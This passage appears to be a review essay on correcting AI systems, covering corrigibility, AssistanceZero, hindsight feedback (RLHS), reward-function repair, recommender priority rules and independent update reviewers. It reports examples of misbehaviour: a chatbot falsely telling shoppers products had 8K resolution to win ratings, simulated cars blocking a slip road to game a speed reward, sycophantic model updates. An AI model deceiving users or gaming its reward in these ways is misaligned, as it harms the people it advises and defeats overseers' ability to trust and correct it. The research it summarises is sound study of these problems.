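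*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires a system's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about the task to be independent of each other. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that let people update the system at any time. It reports success in giving a model such a goal through a prompt, but leaves training a model on one to later work.

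A separate channel for corrections helps them change what a system does, even when they conflict with the system's own assessment. But a car with such a channel might also stop when a toddler tells it to, so someone has to decide whose orders count. People must also notice faults in time, because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* notes, an agent that accepts every update can still do serious damage before anyone requests one.

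### Learning from one broken block

Researchers had mostly tested assistance games in tiny worlds with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person knows the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

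A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the builder's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, it raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

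In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and the player broke one block. The assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. This is a good example of a system interpreting a correction as the person meant it. But the fault was easy to see and undo, and each new house has its own plan, so the correction applies only to the current one. The assistant also relies on an accurate model of how people build, so it could misread someone who builds unusually.

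### Rating advice after seeing the result

A shopper who rates a chatbot right after a conversation is partly rating their expectations of the product, which the chatbot has influenced. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting feedback after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences could be slow or dangerous, so they use a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen next. The chatbot can still describe an unsuitable product as suitable, but it can't change how the product turns out in the simulation.

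In the main test, a chatbot knew the features of three products, and shoppers had to ask about them. Another language model played the shoppers and supplied the training feedback. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two had it, although none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of two trained chatbots. Shoppers scored −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on its price.

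| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The shop was a simple case, though, because participants chose questions from a menu, read prewritten replies, and soon learned whether the product met a clear requirement. The effects of advice about a career or a relationship would be much harder to simulate.

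Judging advice in hindsight helps people notice faults and protects their judgement from false promises. It doesn't help if the advice has changed how they judge the result. Williams and colleagues simulated users who enjoyed a harmful choice and then rated the assistant more highly, so ratings given in hindsight would reward that assistant too. Some Claude users who acted on distorted beliefs still held them afterwards.

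### Repairing a faulty reward

Cursor had to change its reward function by hand when its agent began asking needless questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this kind of repair. Their method keeps the designer's reward and learns what to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

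The software trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It uses these comparisons to update the correction, then trains the policy again.

In one test, the original reward was the average speed of traffic. Self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway and slow it down. Suppose the original reward gives this behaviour 10 points and the reference policy's driving 7, but people prefer the reference policy's driving. The correction could raise the 7 or lower the 10. The method favours lowering the 10, because raising the 7 could also reward the reference policy's mistakes. When the original reward already agrees with people's preferences, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

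Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method for repairing rewards on simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and a robot watering tomatoes. It matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer comparisons. It still worked well when the reference policy was random. But in the insulin simulation, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made treatment worse, so it could still be over-optimised.

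No people took part because asking experts would have been too expensive, so the researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors. An insulin simulation could run for 5,760 steps, and a doctor comparing two such records might miss the important difference. The method can turn a sound judgement into a specific and lasting change, but it depends on people noticing the fault and judging it correctly.

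### Giving stated preferences priority

A recommender could also give what people say they want strict priority over what they do. If a click on "Not interested" only counted as much as ten views, someone trying to stop gambling would cancel it by watching ten betting videos. Under strict priority, the click would stay in force until they withdrew it, however many they watched. TikTok's button doesn't have this priority. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, later viewing brought back some rejected topics, though less often than topics that had only been skipped.

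A strict rule would help the system interpret a rejection correctly and keep following it. But people whose tastes had changed would need an easy way to find and remove old instructions. People who didn't know about the button wouldn't benefit. The rule also can't protect people whose stated preferences the system has influenced. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people sincerely said they wanted to return to the adviser that had told them they were right.

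### Reviewers who can block an update

Reviewers who don't depend on the system's advice or its popularity could examine each update and block it if necessary. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. But OpenAI's staff work for a company that wants more users, so an outside reviewer would be more independent, as long as the company couldn't overrule them.

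What reviewers read matters as much as their authority. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice to only 2% of users. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Standard tests may miss the behaviour, as they did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If the fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

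Speed is another difficulty, because Cursor can release a new version every five hours, which leaves people little time to read conversations. The company could release fewer versions, or it could rely on AI judges for most of the checking, though the judges that Williams and colleagues tested missed many harmful replies.

Independent reviewers can notice faults that users miss, and the system has had less chance to influence the reviewers' judgement. But blocking an update only keeps the existing model in place. If reviewers had stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025, people would have kept using the March version, which was also too sycophantic.
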